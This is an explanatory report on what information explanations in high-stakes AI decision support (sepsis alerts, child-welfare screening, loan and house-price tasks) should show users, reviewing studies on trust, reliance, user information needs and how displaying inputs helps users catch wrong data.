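# What information explanations should show users of high-stakes AI decision support

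## Explanations, trust and correct use

AI decision support is software that advises a person on a case but leaves the decision to them. For example, a hospital system estimates how likely a patient is to deteriorate, and a doctor decides whether to start treatment. A screening tool scores a report of child neglect, and a social worker decides whether to visit. The users here are the doctor and the social worker, and the affected persons are the patient and the child. A decision is high-stakes when a mistake can damage the affected person's health or deprive them of liberty, income or a home, and nobody can easily undo it. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) gives medical diagnosis, credit scoring, and parole and bail decisions as examples.

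In high-stakes settings, the human user usually makes the final decision and takes the blame if it is wrong. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed for human oversight. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found thirteen papers agreeing that the clinician remains responsible. Users who are responsible for a decision need a way to judge the AI's advice. An explanation is any information that comes with the advice and helps the user understand or judge it. The field that develops such information is called explainable AI, or XAI.

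In an invented example, a 71-year-old hospital patient has a heart rate of 118 beats per minute and a lactate of 3.1 mmol/L (lactate is a blood marker of poor oxygen supply). A monitoring system estimates an 18% risk that the patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within six hours. This is above the system's 15% threshold, so it alerts the doctor. The screen could show several kinds of information with the alert.

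| Kind of information | What the doctor would see |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The age, heart rate and lactate that the system used, and when staff took each reading |
| Output and uncertainty | The 18% risk, perhaps with a range around it |
| Reference values | The normal range for lactate, the average risk on the ward, the 15% threshold |
| Reasons | How many points of risk the lactate added, or how low it would have to be for no alert |
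| Comparable cases | Earlier patients with similar readings, and what happened to them |
| Written rationale | A paragraph of prose, usually from a language model, arguing from the readings to the risk |
| System-level information | How often past alerts were right, which patients the training data covered, known limits |

Researchers have studied some types of explanation far more than others. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) found 82 user studies. Fifty-eight showed users which inputs most influenced the output. Only 14 showed examples, and 8 showed counterfactuals, which state what change in the inputs would have changed the output.

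### Trust and reliance

Trust is the user's attitude towards the system. Visser and colleagues quote Lee and See's 2004 definition of trust in automation, which is roughly the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They distinguish trust from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system, so users can trust a system more or less than it deserves.

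Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), participants worked through 15 loan decisions with each AI system and then rated it on items such as predictability, reliability and accuracy. Average trust was 2.98 on a five-point scale without an explanation and 4.22 with an interactive one. This is a large difference in attitude, but the ratings don't measure whether participants approved the right loans.

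Reliance is what users do with the AI's advice, and researchers measure it by counting the decisions that follow that advice. A doctor may distrust the sepsis system and still act on every alert because the ward's protocol requires it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), trust scores and the tendency to follow the AI's recommendation correlated at r = .425, so trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in agreement. Participants who used the underlying evidence tended to trust the system less. One wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", which suggests that distrust sometimes comes before checking. Reliance can also be higher where trust is lower. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, participants rated some versions of the AI's advice as less trustworthy than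 an established clinical score, yet were more likely to agree with the AI.

Much of the XAI literature nevertheless assumes that explaining a system will raise trust in it. Visser and colleagues describe the evidence for this as mixed or inconclusive, and they add that an explanation can show whether advice is sound. If the 3.1 in the sepsis case came from another patient's blood sample, a good explanation ought to lower the doctor's trust in that alert.

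### Over-reliance, under-reliance and correct use

Correct use means following the AI's advice when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. The research literature mostly calls this "appropriate reliance". Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) favour a definition that requires the user both to tell right advice from wrong and to act on the difference.

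Measuring any of these requires a known right answer, which can be hard to define for a risk estimate. In the sepsis case, an 18% risk is neither right nor wrong for a single patient. If the estimate is calibrated, about 82 of every 100 patients who receive it will not develop sepsis within six hours, but that does not make it a mistake for a doctor to examine them. Experimenters can avoid this problem by using yes/no tasks that have a reference standard, such as deciding whether an X-ray shows a fracture.

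It also helps to know what the user would have decided alone. In a sequential experiment, the user records a first judgement, sees the AI's advice, and then makes a final decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes four possible outcomes when the judgement and the advice differ. If the user was right and the advice is wrong, the user can keep the first judgement or switch to the advice, and switching is over-reliance. If the user was wrong and the advice is right, the user has the same choice, and keeping the first judgement is under-reliance. Relative self-reliance is the share of the first kind of case in which the user keeps the first judgement, and relative AI reliance is the share of the second kind in which the user switches.

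When the first judgement and the advice agree, nobody can tell from the final decision whether the user relied on the advice. The scheme therefore defines over-reliance more narrowly than everyday usage does, leaving out users who would have made the same mistake unaided. Sequential experiments, in which people answer before seeing the advice, also differ from ordinary work. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) instead showed people the recommendation at once, on the ground that this is common in real life. The experimenter then sees only whether people agree with the recommendation, and they may agree without relying on it.

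### One hundred cases

Suppose users decide 100 yes/no cases, and the advice is right in 80 of them. Users accept 70% of the advice without an explanation and 80% with one. In both conditions, they accept right and wrong advice at the same rate. Rejecting wrong advice gives the right decision because each case has only two possible answers.

| | 70% accepted | 80% accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice right in 80 cases** | | |
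| Right advice followed | 56 | 64 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 6 | 4 |
| Correct decisions | 62 | 68 |
| **Advice right in 40 cases** | | |
| Right advice followed | 28 | 32 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 18 | 12 |
| Correct decisions | 46 | 44 |

With the better system, accuracy rises from 62 to 68, although users are no better at telling right advice from wrong. They also over-rely on the system more, following 16 of the 20 wrong recommendations instead of 14. With the worse system, the same explanation and the same change in behaviour lead to two fewer correct decisions.

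If a share *p* of the advice is right and users accept a share *r* of it regardless of quality, their accuracy is *rp* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*). Each extra percentage point of acceptance therefore changes accuracy by 2*p* − 1 percentage points, which is a gain of 0.6 when *p* is 80%, a loss of 0.2 when *p* is 40%, and no change when *p* is 50%. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) arrives at the same quantity for the average benefit when a user yields to advice regardless of whether it is right.

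The gain from 62 to 68 means six people get a better decision, but it comes from the quality of the advice and would shrink or reverse in a hospital where the system performed worse. Accuracy alone does not show this. *Does More Advice Help?* defines appropriate reliance as the chance of matching a correct prediction or differing from an incorrect one. In a yes/no task, this equals decision accuracy, so the explanation above would score as an improvement. Two separate rates are more informative because they show that users followed more of the right advice (up from 70% to 80%) but rejected less of the wrong advice (down from 30% to 20%).

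Overall acceptance is no better a guide to correct use. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a case in which an AI is right two times in three and people follow its advice two times in three. Their accuracy could be anything from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which third of the advice they reject. An explanation can also improve correct use without changing acceptance. If users in the 80-right example still accepted 70 recommendations, but 62 of them were right and only 8 wrong, they would decide 74 cases correctly.

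An experiment therefore needs cases with wrong advice and a group that gets the advice without the explanation. If all 100 recommendations were right, accuracy would equal the acceptance rate, and an explanation that only persuaded users would appear to improve decisions by ten points. The advice-only group is needed to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. Suppose unaided users would have decided 55 cases correctly. Comparing them with the group shown explanations gives a gain of 13, but 7 of those come from the advice alone. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates the two effects by revealing the prediction and the explanation in stages within one decision. This removes the need for a separate advice-only group, but each stage also gives the user another chance to think, which a separate group would avoid.

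Explanations can persuade users without helping them judge whether the AI is right. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), summarizing earlier controlled studies, notes that explanations can increase reliance without improving the joint performance of human and AI.

### What researchers measure in practice

In healthcare, researchers ask users about trust much more often than they test whether that trust is warranted. Strong and colleagues reviewed 140 studies, 57 of which explicitly measured trust. Of these, 41 used self-reports, 17 observed behaviour, such as how often clinicians overrode the AI, and 6 used calibration measures, which compare trust with whether the system was right. Some studies used more than one method. In 28 of the 57, users reported higher trust, confidence or willingness to adopt the system.

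That last figure covers AI systems with and without explanations, so it is weak evidence about explanations in particular. It is also not evidence of correct use, and Strong and colleagues warn against reading it that way. Ten of the 57 studies described misplaced trust or distrust, including clinicians who accepted wrong recommendations. The review also identified 53 studies in which explanations or displays of uncertainty featured prominently. Of these, 38 reported better interpretability and diagnostic accuracy. Twenty-two, including some of the same studies, found that the format mattered, with some formats adding mental effort or making the AI seem more certain than it was. Of the 140 studies, 86 included a comparison, but they compared clinicians using AI with clinicians working alone, which doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice.

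Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed 82 studies that evaluated explanations. About 30 measured trust, and 23 measured performance by checking users' decisions against the truth. Only two measured "reliance", which in this review means willingness to hand control to the machine. Six measured changed decisions, which the reviewers count separately under "explanation power", but a changed decision is not necessarily a better one. Many of the studies were also very small, with 16 participants or fewer in 21 of the 41 purely quantitative ones.

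Raees and Papangelis screened 729 search results and kept 22 peer-reviewed experiments that measured appropriate reliance, over-reliance or under-reliance with objective counts. Twenty of the 22 used novices, and the most common topics were education, business and leisure. The interventions, which included explanations, improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. These experiments come closest to measuring correct use, but they provide little evidence about specialists, and much of the research on clinicians relies on self-reports.

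### Repeated use

A doctor meets a sepsis system again and again, and behaviour on the first alert may be a poor guide to behaviour on the two-hundredth. Wang and Baiocchi looked at 274 trials that compared assisted with unassisted decisions. Only 51 examined how the effect changed with exposure or what remained after the assistance stopped. The median trial had each person make 28 decisions; a doctor who sees four alerts a shift gets there in seven shifts. (This was a rapid review in which an AI tool did the screening and one author corrected its data, so the counts are approximate.)

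They divide the effect of assistance into parts. The immediate effect is what happens when a user first gets advice. The habituation effect is the difference between a user who has had advice all along and one who is getting it for the first time at the same point. The two add up to the total effect and can have opposite signs, so a system that helps at first may stop helping. They also measure a skilling effect by removing the advice and testing whether users now decide better or worse than people who never had it.

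As users become habituated, they may develop automation bias and agree more often whatever the advice, develop alert fatigue and ignore more of it, or gradually learn when the system fails. Accuracy is a poor way to distinguish these outcomes. In the example where 80 of 100 recommendations are right, a rise in acceptance from 70% to 90% increases accuracy from 62% to 74%, which looks like learning, but the number of wrong recommendations that users catch falls from 6 to 2.

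Common trial designs can also miss the drift. Some trials randomize case by case whether users see the advice, so each user builds up less exposure than in real use. Wang and Baiocchi calculate that, under a simple model of automation bias, the estimated effect on accuracy in a long trial differs from the true effect by −(1 − *s*)(2*p* − 1)*b*, where *s* is the share of cases with advice, *p* is the share of cases the system gets right, and *b* is the rise in agreement that full exposure would produce. If users see advice in half the cases, the system is right 80% of the time and agreement would rise by 20 percentage points, the trial understates the effect on accuracy by 6 points. If the system is right only 40% of the time, the trial makes it look 2 points less harmful than it would be in real use.

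These trials vary the advice, and there is even less evidence on explanations over time. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found that most of the systems in their review were prototypes that users tried at a single point in time. A doctor who studies every feature contribution in a half-hour experiment may stop looking at them within a month, and may also learn which explanations to doubt. Strong and colleagues also describe studies in which clinicians' trust fell sharply after they saw the system fail, even though its performance was within the expected range.

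One sepsis system in the review by Strong and colleagues was in daily use and issued alerts through the hospital's electronic records. Its evaluators tracked how often an alert led to action, whether staff completed the screening and started the treatment protocol, and sepsis mortality adjusted for risk. The ratio of actions to alerts measures reliance. To measure correct use, the evaluators would also have to record for each alert whether acting was the right decision.

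## What users say they need to know

Designers choosing what to put on the screen often start by asking people what they want to know. Researchers have turned the answers into lists of information needs, which depend heavily on whom the researchers asked and what they showed them.

Early lists of what users need to know consist of questions. *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) credits Lim and Dey with five "intelligibility" questions that users of an unfamiliar system may ask: what, why, why not, what if and how to. In the sepsis example, a doctor could ask what the system estimates, why it raised an alert, why it didn't raise one an hour earlier, what the risk would be if the lactate were 1.8, and how the readings would have to change for the alert to stop.

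The XAI Question Bank, which Liao, Gruen and Miller published in 2020, is longer. Its main headings include input, output, performance, how, why, why not and what if, so it also covers facts about the system as a whole, such as its training data and the mistakes it is likely to make. According to Schmude and colleagues, the questions came from AI developers and designers. They know what information a model can provide, but they don't have to decide whether to treat a patient.

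### A catalogue of information and actions

Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, asked what users would do with each piece of information. They interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers for 72 minutes on average. The doctors imagined using an AI recommendation to choose a drug dose for a patient whom other doctors were also treating. The teachers imagined placing students in courses of different levels. Everyone thought aloud about how they would use a mock-up of a screen. Its buttons did nothing, so participants described what they would want each one to do. The researchers derived 12 categories of information in four groups, and 60 actions, from 737 quotations.

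| Group | Category | What participants wanted to know | What they would do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model exposure | User variables | Which data about this case led to the output | See their options, compare the output with other knowledge |
| | Alternative outcomes with the model | How other data would change the output | Foresee outcomes, change a decision |
| Model creation | Model specification | The algorithm, how it works, its accuracy | Judge its performance |
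| | AI creators' assumptions | How the developers expected people to work with it | Decide whether to use it |
| | Data sourcing and use | Where the data came from and how new data enter | Set expectations, decide whether to use it |
| User environment | Cross references | What trusted outside sources say | Compare and validate the output, consult someone |
| | Qualifications | The credentials of the developers, cited experts and other users | Validate the information |
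| | Other users' experiences | Whether colleagues accepted the advice, and why | Understand their choices, notice patterns |
| | Relationships with other users | Who else is involved in the decision | Understand their own responsibility, share a decision |
| User accountability | Pathways for system support | How to report a problem and how soon someone will respond | Contact the right person |
| | Consequences for user | What using the system could mean for them | Set expectations, prevent harm |
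| | Consequences with other stakeholders | What it could mean for patients, students and families | Explain the output to them, prevent harm |

Most of the first two groups would fit in the Question Bank. The other two groups, which contain seven of the twelve categories, concern the people and institutions around the system. One doctor said it would matter to them whether a third-year resident or a pain specialist had rejected the recommended drug. Another wanted an answer to a medical query within 20 minutes. A teacher said that waiting a semester for an error to be fixed would destroy any faith in the system, because the placement decision could not wait.

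Participants mentioned cross references more often than any other category. Doctors wanted practice guidelines and PubMed, a database of medical research, and teachers wanted state standards (one also liked seeing a student's results next to the state average). Cross references let users check a model's output against a separate source, unlike a list of the inputs that raised a risk score, which comes from the same model as the score. A doctor who finds that the recommended dose exceeds the guideline has a reason to question that recommendation, even without knowing how the model works.

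The 60 actions include 13 that users take inside the system, such as messaging a colleague, and 17 that they take outside it, such as phoning a pharmacist. The remaining 30 are "mental state actions", such as comparing outputs, validating information or recognizing an option. In the interviews, the researchers counted 2,190 instances of mental state actions, compared with 200 of actions inside the system and 270 of actions outside it.

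That proportion needs some caution, because people who think aloud in front of a screen with buttons that don't work will mostly report thoughts. The mental category is also very broad, covering both validating the output and having feelings about the system. One doctor, asked what they would do with information about the variables, answered, "I think I would trust the application more." Mansi and colleagues count this as an action, but by the definitions used here it is a change in trust, which could accompany good advice or bad. Comparing the output with a guideline more plausibly supports correct use, because the comparison can count against the system's output.

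Interview participants also did not distinguish between the model, the explanation and the rest of the interface, which makes their feedback on explanations hard to interpret. A caseworker who says that "the system" doesn't fit the way they screen children may mean the risk score, the reasons given for it, or the lack of any way to contact a colleague. Developers who assume the complaint is about the model may spend months improving the wrong thing.

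### What clinicians asked for

Interviews about a system in daily use are less artificial than interviews about a mock-up. For *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022) interviewed eight nurses, eight doctors and a physician assistant who had used CONCERN, a system that warns of patient deterioration, for one to six months. CONCERN estimates risk from nurses' records, including the wording of their notes and how often they take vital signs. It shows a green, yellow or red circle next to the patient's name, and a click opens a dashboard with the factors behind the colour.

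These clinicians judged the system's accuracy mainly by whether it agreed with their own impression of the patient, and trusted it more or less accordingly. This is a poor way to judge a single alert, because an alert is most valuable when it contradicts the clinician's impression and the clinician has missed something. Some of those interviewed avoided this problem by treating the colour as one more data point and a disagreement as a reason to look again. One doctor expected to rely on such a tool more during night cover, when they knew the patients less well.

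They also wanted evidence that the system helped patients, both from published studies and from colleagues who had caught a deteriorating patient in time. CONCERN doesn't recommend any action. One doctor wanted a rule that tied each score to a response, but others found a red circle useful enough as a reason to open the chart, visit the patient or ask the nurses whether they were worried.

Many users wanted to know which single value had turned the circle yellow. Schwartz and colleagues point out that many predictive systems have no such value, and that presenting one as the cause would be inaccurate. One nurse did not know whether the system used vital signs or lab results, although the dashboard lists the factors. More information would not have solved that problem, which lay in training or in getting people to open the dashboard.

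Some nurses asked how to document "correctly" for the score, and a few had changed what they wrote so that the colour would match their own view of the patient. Explaining to nurses which entries raise the score may therefore alter the data the score depends on.

None of the 17 clinicians asked for a certainty score or an accuracy figure, but when the interviewer raised the idea, they agreed that one would be helpful. Clinicians in an earlier study of simulated systems had said they wanted a certainty score. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that the setting may explain the difference, because clinicians with real patients can check the system against what they see at the bedside.

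Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues (2021), in *Human-centered XAI*, gave clinicians a ready-made list instead. They drew 20 kinds of information from the literature and asked six Dutch paediatricians to rate each from 1 to 5 for importance. The case was a fictitious seven-year-old with signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The paediatricians imagined a system that first agreed with their diagnosis and then found no abnormality. Whether it agreed or not, all six gave a 4 or 5 to the following:

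- the patient information that the system used
- the evidence for the diagnosis
- the evidence against it
- other possible diagnoses
- how certain the system was
- what further information would make it more certain
- how well it performed on similar cases

The paediatricians cared more about seeing contrary evidence from a system than about including it in their own explanations to colleagues and parents. This fits the discussion afterwards, when they said they valued the system mostly for helping them be more critical.

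These ratings are less useful for deciding what to leave out. Four-fifths of the median ratings were above the midpoint of the scale, and every item got a 5 from at least one paediatrician. All six paediatricians also expected their needs to change with experience. They thought certainty and the evidence for and against would stay important, while the list of inputs and the diagnoses in similar cases would matter less.

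In a second session, the same six paediatricians saw 12 interface designs. The only design they all agreed would improve their decisions was a comparison with other cases, which had not been among the seven items above. All six rated a display of the system's past performance 4 or 5 for importance, including one who did not find it understandable. Evidently, people can want a type of information and still be unable to use it when they see it.

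### What lay people asked for

The people affected by a decision are often lay people, whose questions can differ from those of professional users. Schmude and colleagues recruited 24 people with little or no experience of AI and asked them to vote on adopting one of two systems. One was an algorithm that predicts job-seekers' chances of employment, which the Austrian employment agency had commissioned but never used live. The other was a wristband that detects falls in older people. Participants asked whatever they liked for 15 minutes, and for another 15 they could consult a shortened version of the Question Bank. A researcher answered their questions aloud.

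Most participants were job-seekers or retired people, but nine were likely users of such systems: job counsellors, care workers and one doctor. These nine knew little about AI but a good deal about their work. One counsellor wanted to know whether there would still be room for conversation with job-seekers, since some people open up only at the third or fourth meeting.

The researchers used these questions to build an "XAI Novice Question Bank" with four categories. Most of the questions on the system's specifications and data were already in Liao and colleagues' bank, but Schmude and colleagues marked none of the questions on context and usage as appearing there. These new questions include why an institution wants the system, who is responsible for it, how it would affect relations between people, and how it fits into existing procedures, including the options for correcting a mistake.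 Participants who saw high risks tended to ask about the intentions behind the system, and those who saw low risks asked how it worked.

The questions also depended on the system. The employment algorithm drew 28 of the 31 questions about which features the system considers, and the wristband drew 30 of the 31 about practical operation, such as charging and waterproofing. A general list of needs can hardly predict these differences, so a designer would have to ask users again for each new system.

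*AI Healthcare System Interface*, by Larasati, De Liddo and Motta, covers a case where the user is also the person affected. The researchers asked 12 lay people about a hypothetical system that people would use to assess their own breast cancer risk from scans. They also interviewed three doctors and three AI specialists, then had the lay people rate the experts' suggestions from 0 to 10. The median rating was 10 for information about the disease, treatment options, the next step, the input and the result, and for a chance to check the input. It was 7 for information about how the system works. One participant said that anyone who has just read that they have cancer won't be interested in the system's process.

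Participants also wanted bad news delivered with care, a way to make a doctor's appointment, and information about who had developed or approved the system. A doctor using the sepsis system needs little of this from the screen, because they already know the disease and the next step. Larasati and colleagues turned the results into 14 design guidelines and a prototype, but had not yet tested whether the prototype helped anyone make a considered judgement about trust.

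### The lists side by side

The table shows where each list covers a topic. "No" for the Question Bank means that none of its main headings is devoted to that topic.

| Topic | Question Bank | Paediatricians' 20 items | Doctors and teachers | Users of the warning system | Voters on two AI systems | Lay users of a cancer app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
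| Reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly general logic | Optional |
| Accuracy or errors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only when prompted | Yes | Yes |
| Who built or approved it | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What colleagues or others think | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Where to get help or report errors | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every list includes the inputs and some explanation of how the system turns them into an output. The differences are mostly in the lower half. The Question Bank came from developers and designers, and researchers compiled the paediatricians' 20 items from the literature. Both concentrate on what a model or its test results can supply. When people can speak freely about their work, they also ask who is responsible for the system, what others thought of it and whom to call. These needs are easy to overlook because techniques for explaining a model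 can't provide this information, but they are among the simplest to meet.

Showing users what others think is riskier. Some of the voters wanted someone else to make the whole judgement, and one asked the researcher, "Would you have said yes to this system?" If a colleague gives a reason for rejecting a drug, such as an allergy that the system ignored, the next doctor can check it, whereas a bare count of acceptances only gives them a majority to follow. One doctor interviewed by Mansi and colleagues also worried that information from other users could spread anecdotes at the expense of evidence.

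### How far a stated need can guide design

None of these five studies checked participants' decisions against a right answer, so none can show that giving users the information they say they need helps them use a system correctly. Schmude and colleagues came closest to testing this, in a study where participants received answers to their own questions. Nine became more confident in their vote, but only four reported a better understanding of the system, and six reported a worse one. A drop in reported understanding may be a good sign if people have discovered how much they don't know. The rise in confidence is harder to justify because it did not seem to depend on understanding.

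The samples are also small: 14, 17, 6, 24 and 12 people, plus six experts. This is less of a problem for finding out which kinds of need exist, since Schwartz and colleagues heard nothing new after their eleventh interview. But it makes rankings of those needs unreliable, so a designer should not drop a category because 14 people in two professions mentioned it less often than another.

The bigger problem is probably that what researchers show people influences what they say they need. The mock-up in Mansi and colleagues' study had a search bar that connected to research papers, teaching standards and local information. Many participants relied on it when they talked about cross references, so it may partly explain why that category ranked first. The paediatricians rated certainty highly when it was on a list, but the users of a real warning system never brought it up themselves. The voters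 asked most of their data questions and all of their reliability questions only after they had seen the Question Bank, though they asked about errors and limitations without help.

The wording of a question can change what the answer should contain. One voter read out the Question Bank's question about the size of the training sample, which can be answered with a number. Another asked, "The sample size of the data, I assume, is large enough?", which requires a judgement about whether the data are sufficient for the task. Few lay people could make that judgement themselves if they were given only the number.

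Removing all prompts would not solve this, because people cannot ask for information they don't know exists. Several voters said at the end that they were still missing something important but couldn't say what. A doctor who has never seen a system confuse two patients' blood samples may not think to ask where a lactate reading came from.

Interviews are still useful because they reveal actions that accuracy experiments never measure. In a typical experiment, the user can only accept or reject the advice, but a doctor who suspects that the lactate reading is wrong would instead repeat the test. Doctors and teachers in the study by Mansi and colleagues also described correcting data, consulting a specialist, explaining a decision to a family and no longer using the system. Interviews also reach specialists, who rarely take part in experiments on reliance.

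Mansi and colleagues propose that developers state which action each piece of information should lead to and check whether users take that action. This would make a stated need testable. For example, a hospital that adds the time and source of each reading to its sepsis alerts could compare how many wrong readings staff correct, and how many correct readings they needlessly repeat, with and without this information.

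## The inputs: what the system was told and what it did not see

Users can often check an input even when they can't check the output. A doctor can't confirm that a patient's risk of sepsis is 18%, but they can look up the lactate result or repeat the test. Showing the inputs means showing the case data the system used, with enough information about where the data came from for the user to judge whether they are right.

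### What an input display can contain

| Information | In the sepsis case | What the doctor could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Lactate 3.1 mmol/L | The lab report gives a different number |
| Time | Blood drawn at 06:10 | The reading is older than the latest treatment |
| Source | Lactate from the laboratory, heart rate from a bedside monitor, age from the patient record | The monitor's sensor has slipped off |
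| Status | Measured, typed in by hand, or filled in by the system | Nobody took this measurement |
| Facts not received | How the patient looks, what the family reports | The doctor knows something that the system doesn't |

The source of each input matters because inputs can go wrong in different ways. A monitor can lose contact, a record can be out of date, and a person typing can misplace a decimal point. The time of each input matters most when the case changes quickly, but a teacher interviewed by Mansi and colleagues also called it vital that a course placement use the most current data. A doctor in the same study said knowing the variables would help them think of alternative treatments, for instance if the patient had already tried the drug gabapentin and not tolerated it.

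None of this shows how much each input mattered. A feature contribution might show that the lactate result added eight points to the risk, and that can accurately describe the model even if the blood came from another patient.

### A missing lactate

Many prediction models need a number for every input. When one is missing, the system has to fill it in, which statisticians call imputation. A simple method is to use the average. Suppose the patient's lactate is 3.1 but the laboratory hasn't returned the result. The system uses the ward average of 1.1 without telling the user, and estimates the risk at 10% instead of 18%. The alert threshold is 15%, so no alert fires.

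If the patient's page shows only the 10%, it looks the same as it would for a patient with a measured lactate of 1.1. The doctor may still suspect sepsis from the heart rate or the patient's appearance, but has no reason to think the system had no lactate result.

Adding the value alone could make matters worse, because "Lactate 1.1" looks like a normal result. A doctor who is still waiting for the laboratory will notice that something is wrong, but a colleague who takes over the shift may think the test came back normal and not chase it. The display also needs to show that nobody has measured the lactate and that 1.1 is the ward average. The doctor can then call the laboratory and treat the 10% as provisional.

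Without an alert, the doctor may never open even a well-labelled display. Explanations that come with alerts can therefore expose wrong inputs that raise the estimated risk, but not those that keep it below the alert threshold. To flag those, the hospital would need a separate notice, such as a mark beside the patient's name on the ward list.

*Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) presents a prototype called SepsisLab, which estimates the risk now and over the next four hours from the available results and shows its uncertainty as a band around the estimate. It also recommends up to five missing laboratory tests, ranked by how much each would reduce that uncertainty. A clinician can select a test and see how the risk and the band might change before ordering it. In the example, the doctor could see that the missing lactate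 might decide whether the risk crosses the threshold.

The algorithm also estimates the projected change, so that estimate can be wrong for the same reasons as the risk score. Six clinicians who evaluated the prototype were strongly interested in using it, but their interest doesn't show that they would diagnose sepsis earlier or more accurately with it.

### Wrong inputs at a child-welfare hotline

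A software fault at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see how professionals respond to wrong inputs in real work. Hotline workers take calls about possible neglect or abuse and decide whether to have them investigated. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 for each call. One model estimates each child's chance of being the subject of another call, and a second estimates the chance of being placed outside the home. The tool shows the highest score across both models and all the children. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool also labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

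The tool draws its inputs from county databases. Some time after the launch, the live queries were found to have been returning 0 for some counts and yes/no indicators that should have had other values. The model could therefore process a family with a history of welfare involvement as if it had none. Because zero is a legitimate value, these errors did not look like missing data, as blanks would have. Other inputs differed because information about a case had changed since the call.

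*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores that workers saw with scores recalculated afterwards. Most were equal or close, but some differed enough to change whether a call got the mandatory label. The system showed workers only the score and the label, without reasons or input values. Workers also had the content of the call and could open the administrative records, which still contained the correct information. The analysis covers 11,802 calls from before and after the system's launch.

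| Calls after the launch | Share that workers sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| All calls labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Calls labelled mandatory that should not have been | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, recalculated score higher | Almost 60% |
| Other calls with a displayed score of 11–15 | About 30% |

In the 11–15 band, workers investigated the underestimated calls about twice as often as the others. If they had followed the scores blindly, they would have investigated calls with the same displayed score at the same rate. When the recalculated score warranted the mandatory label, they investigated at roughly the same rate even if the displayed score was more than 12 points too low. They were less successful with overestimates. They investigated overestimated calls at a clearly different rate only in the highest band, where they still investigated more than half of the calls that wrongly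 carried the mandatory label.

The workers took the tool into account at least some of the time. Of the calls whose recalculated score warranted the label, they investigated 58% before the launch and 71% after it, while their overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%.

The 57% can't be read as a rate of over-reliance, because nobody knows what the workers would have decided without the score. Some of those calls may have deserved an investigation because of what the caller said. The recalculated score is also only a better-informed estimate, so it can't establish whether a child was in danger. Outcomes after the investigations offer some support for the workers' choices. In the 11–15 band, more than half of the investigated calls with an underestimated score led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. But this outcome is available only for calls that workers chose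 to investigate, so it can't be used to estimate how many children they missed.

The data also do not show that workers noticed anything wrong with the scores. A worker who hears an alarming call and orders an investigation regardless of the score looks the same in the data as one who realizes the score has missed the family's history. These workers had learned to make decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people hired later would do as well.

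De-Arteaga and colleagues think that workers might have detected the fault if they had seen the inputs. Someone who read "previous referrals: 0" for a family they knew from earlier calls could have reported it, and a single report might have led to a correction for every family. But workers might also have trusted the short list of inputs as a summary of the records and stopped opening the records themselves, which would have weakened the check that probably protected many of these children. Because no worker saw the inputs, the study can't show which would have happened. A designer could reduce the risk that workers stop opening the records by linking each displayed value to its original record.

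### Facts the model never receives

Even with every database query working, the tool could not take account of what the caller said. In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) studied such "unobservables", which are facts *Z* that influence an outcome *Y* but are not among the inputs *X* that the model uses to predict it. Users sometimes know these facts, as when a teacher can see that a pupil looks upset. In earlier interviews, child-welfare call screeners had been unsure which information their model received, and they wanted more help from the interface in working it out.

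In the experiment, 664 people in the United States predicted the sale prices of 24 houses. Everyone saw eight features of each house and a prediction from a model that used only five of them. The model did not use the number of full bathrooms, a rating of the materials and finish, or the type of heating. One group received no notice of this, a second received a notice at the start, and a third received the notice and also saw the three features highlighted for every house. Participants learned the true price after each of the first 12 houses but not after the last 12, which supplied the main results.

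Repeated highlighting changed how people used the information. In that group, a combination of the model's prediction and the three missing features explained participants' own predictions better, leaving almost 50% less unexplained error. The change came from people with more experience browsing for homes, who otherwise tended to rely on their own judgment of the house. One experienced participant who had seen only the initial notice cited the missing information as a reason for ignoring the model.

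Neither notice produced a statistically significant change in accuracy for participants overall. With no notice, participants' estimates were on average $17,466 closer to the true price than the model's. They were $15,560 closer with the initial notice and $20,226 closer with repeated highlighting. Among less experienced people, however, the initial notice alone increased errors. Holstein and colleagues suggest that it may have lowered their trust in the model without showing them how to use it better.

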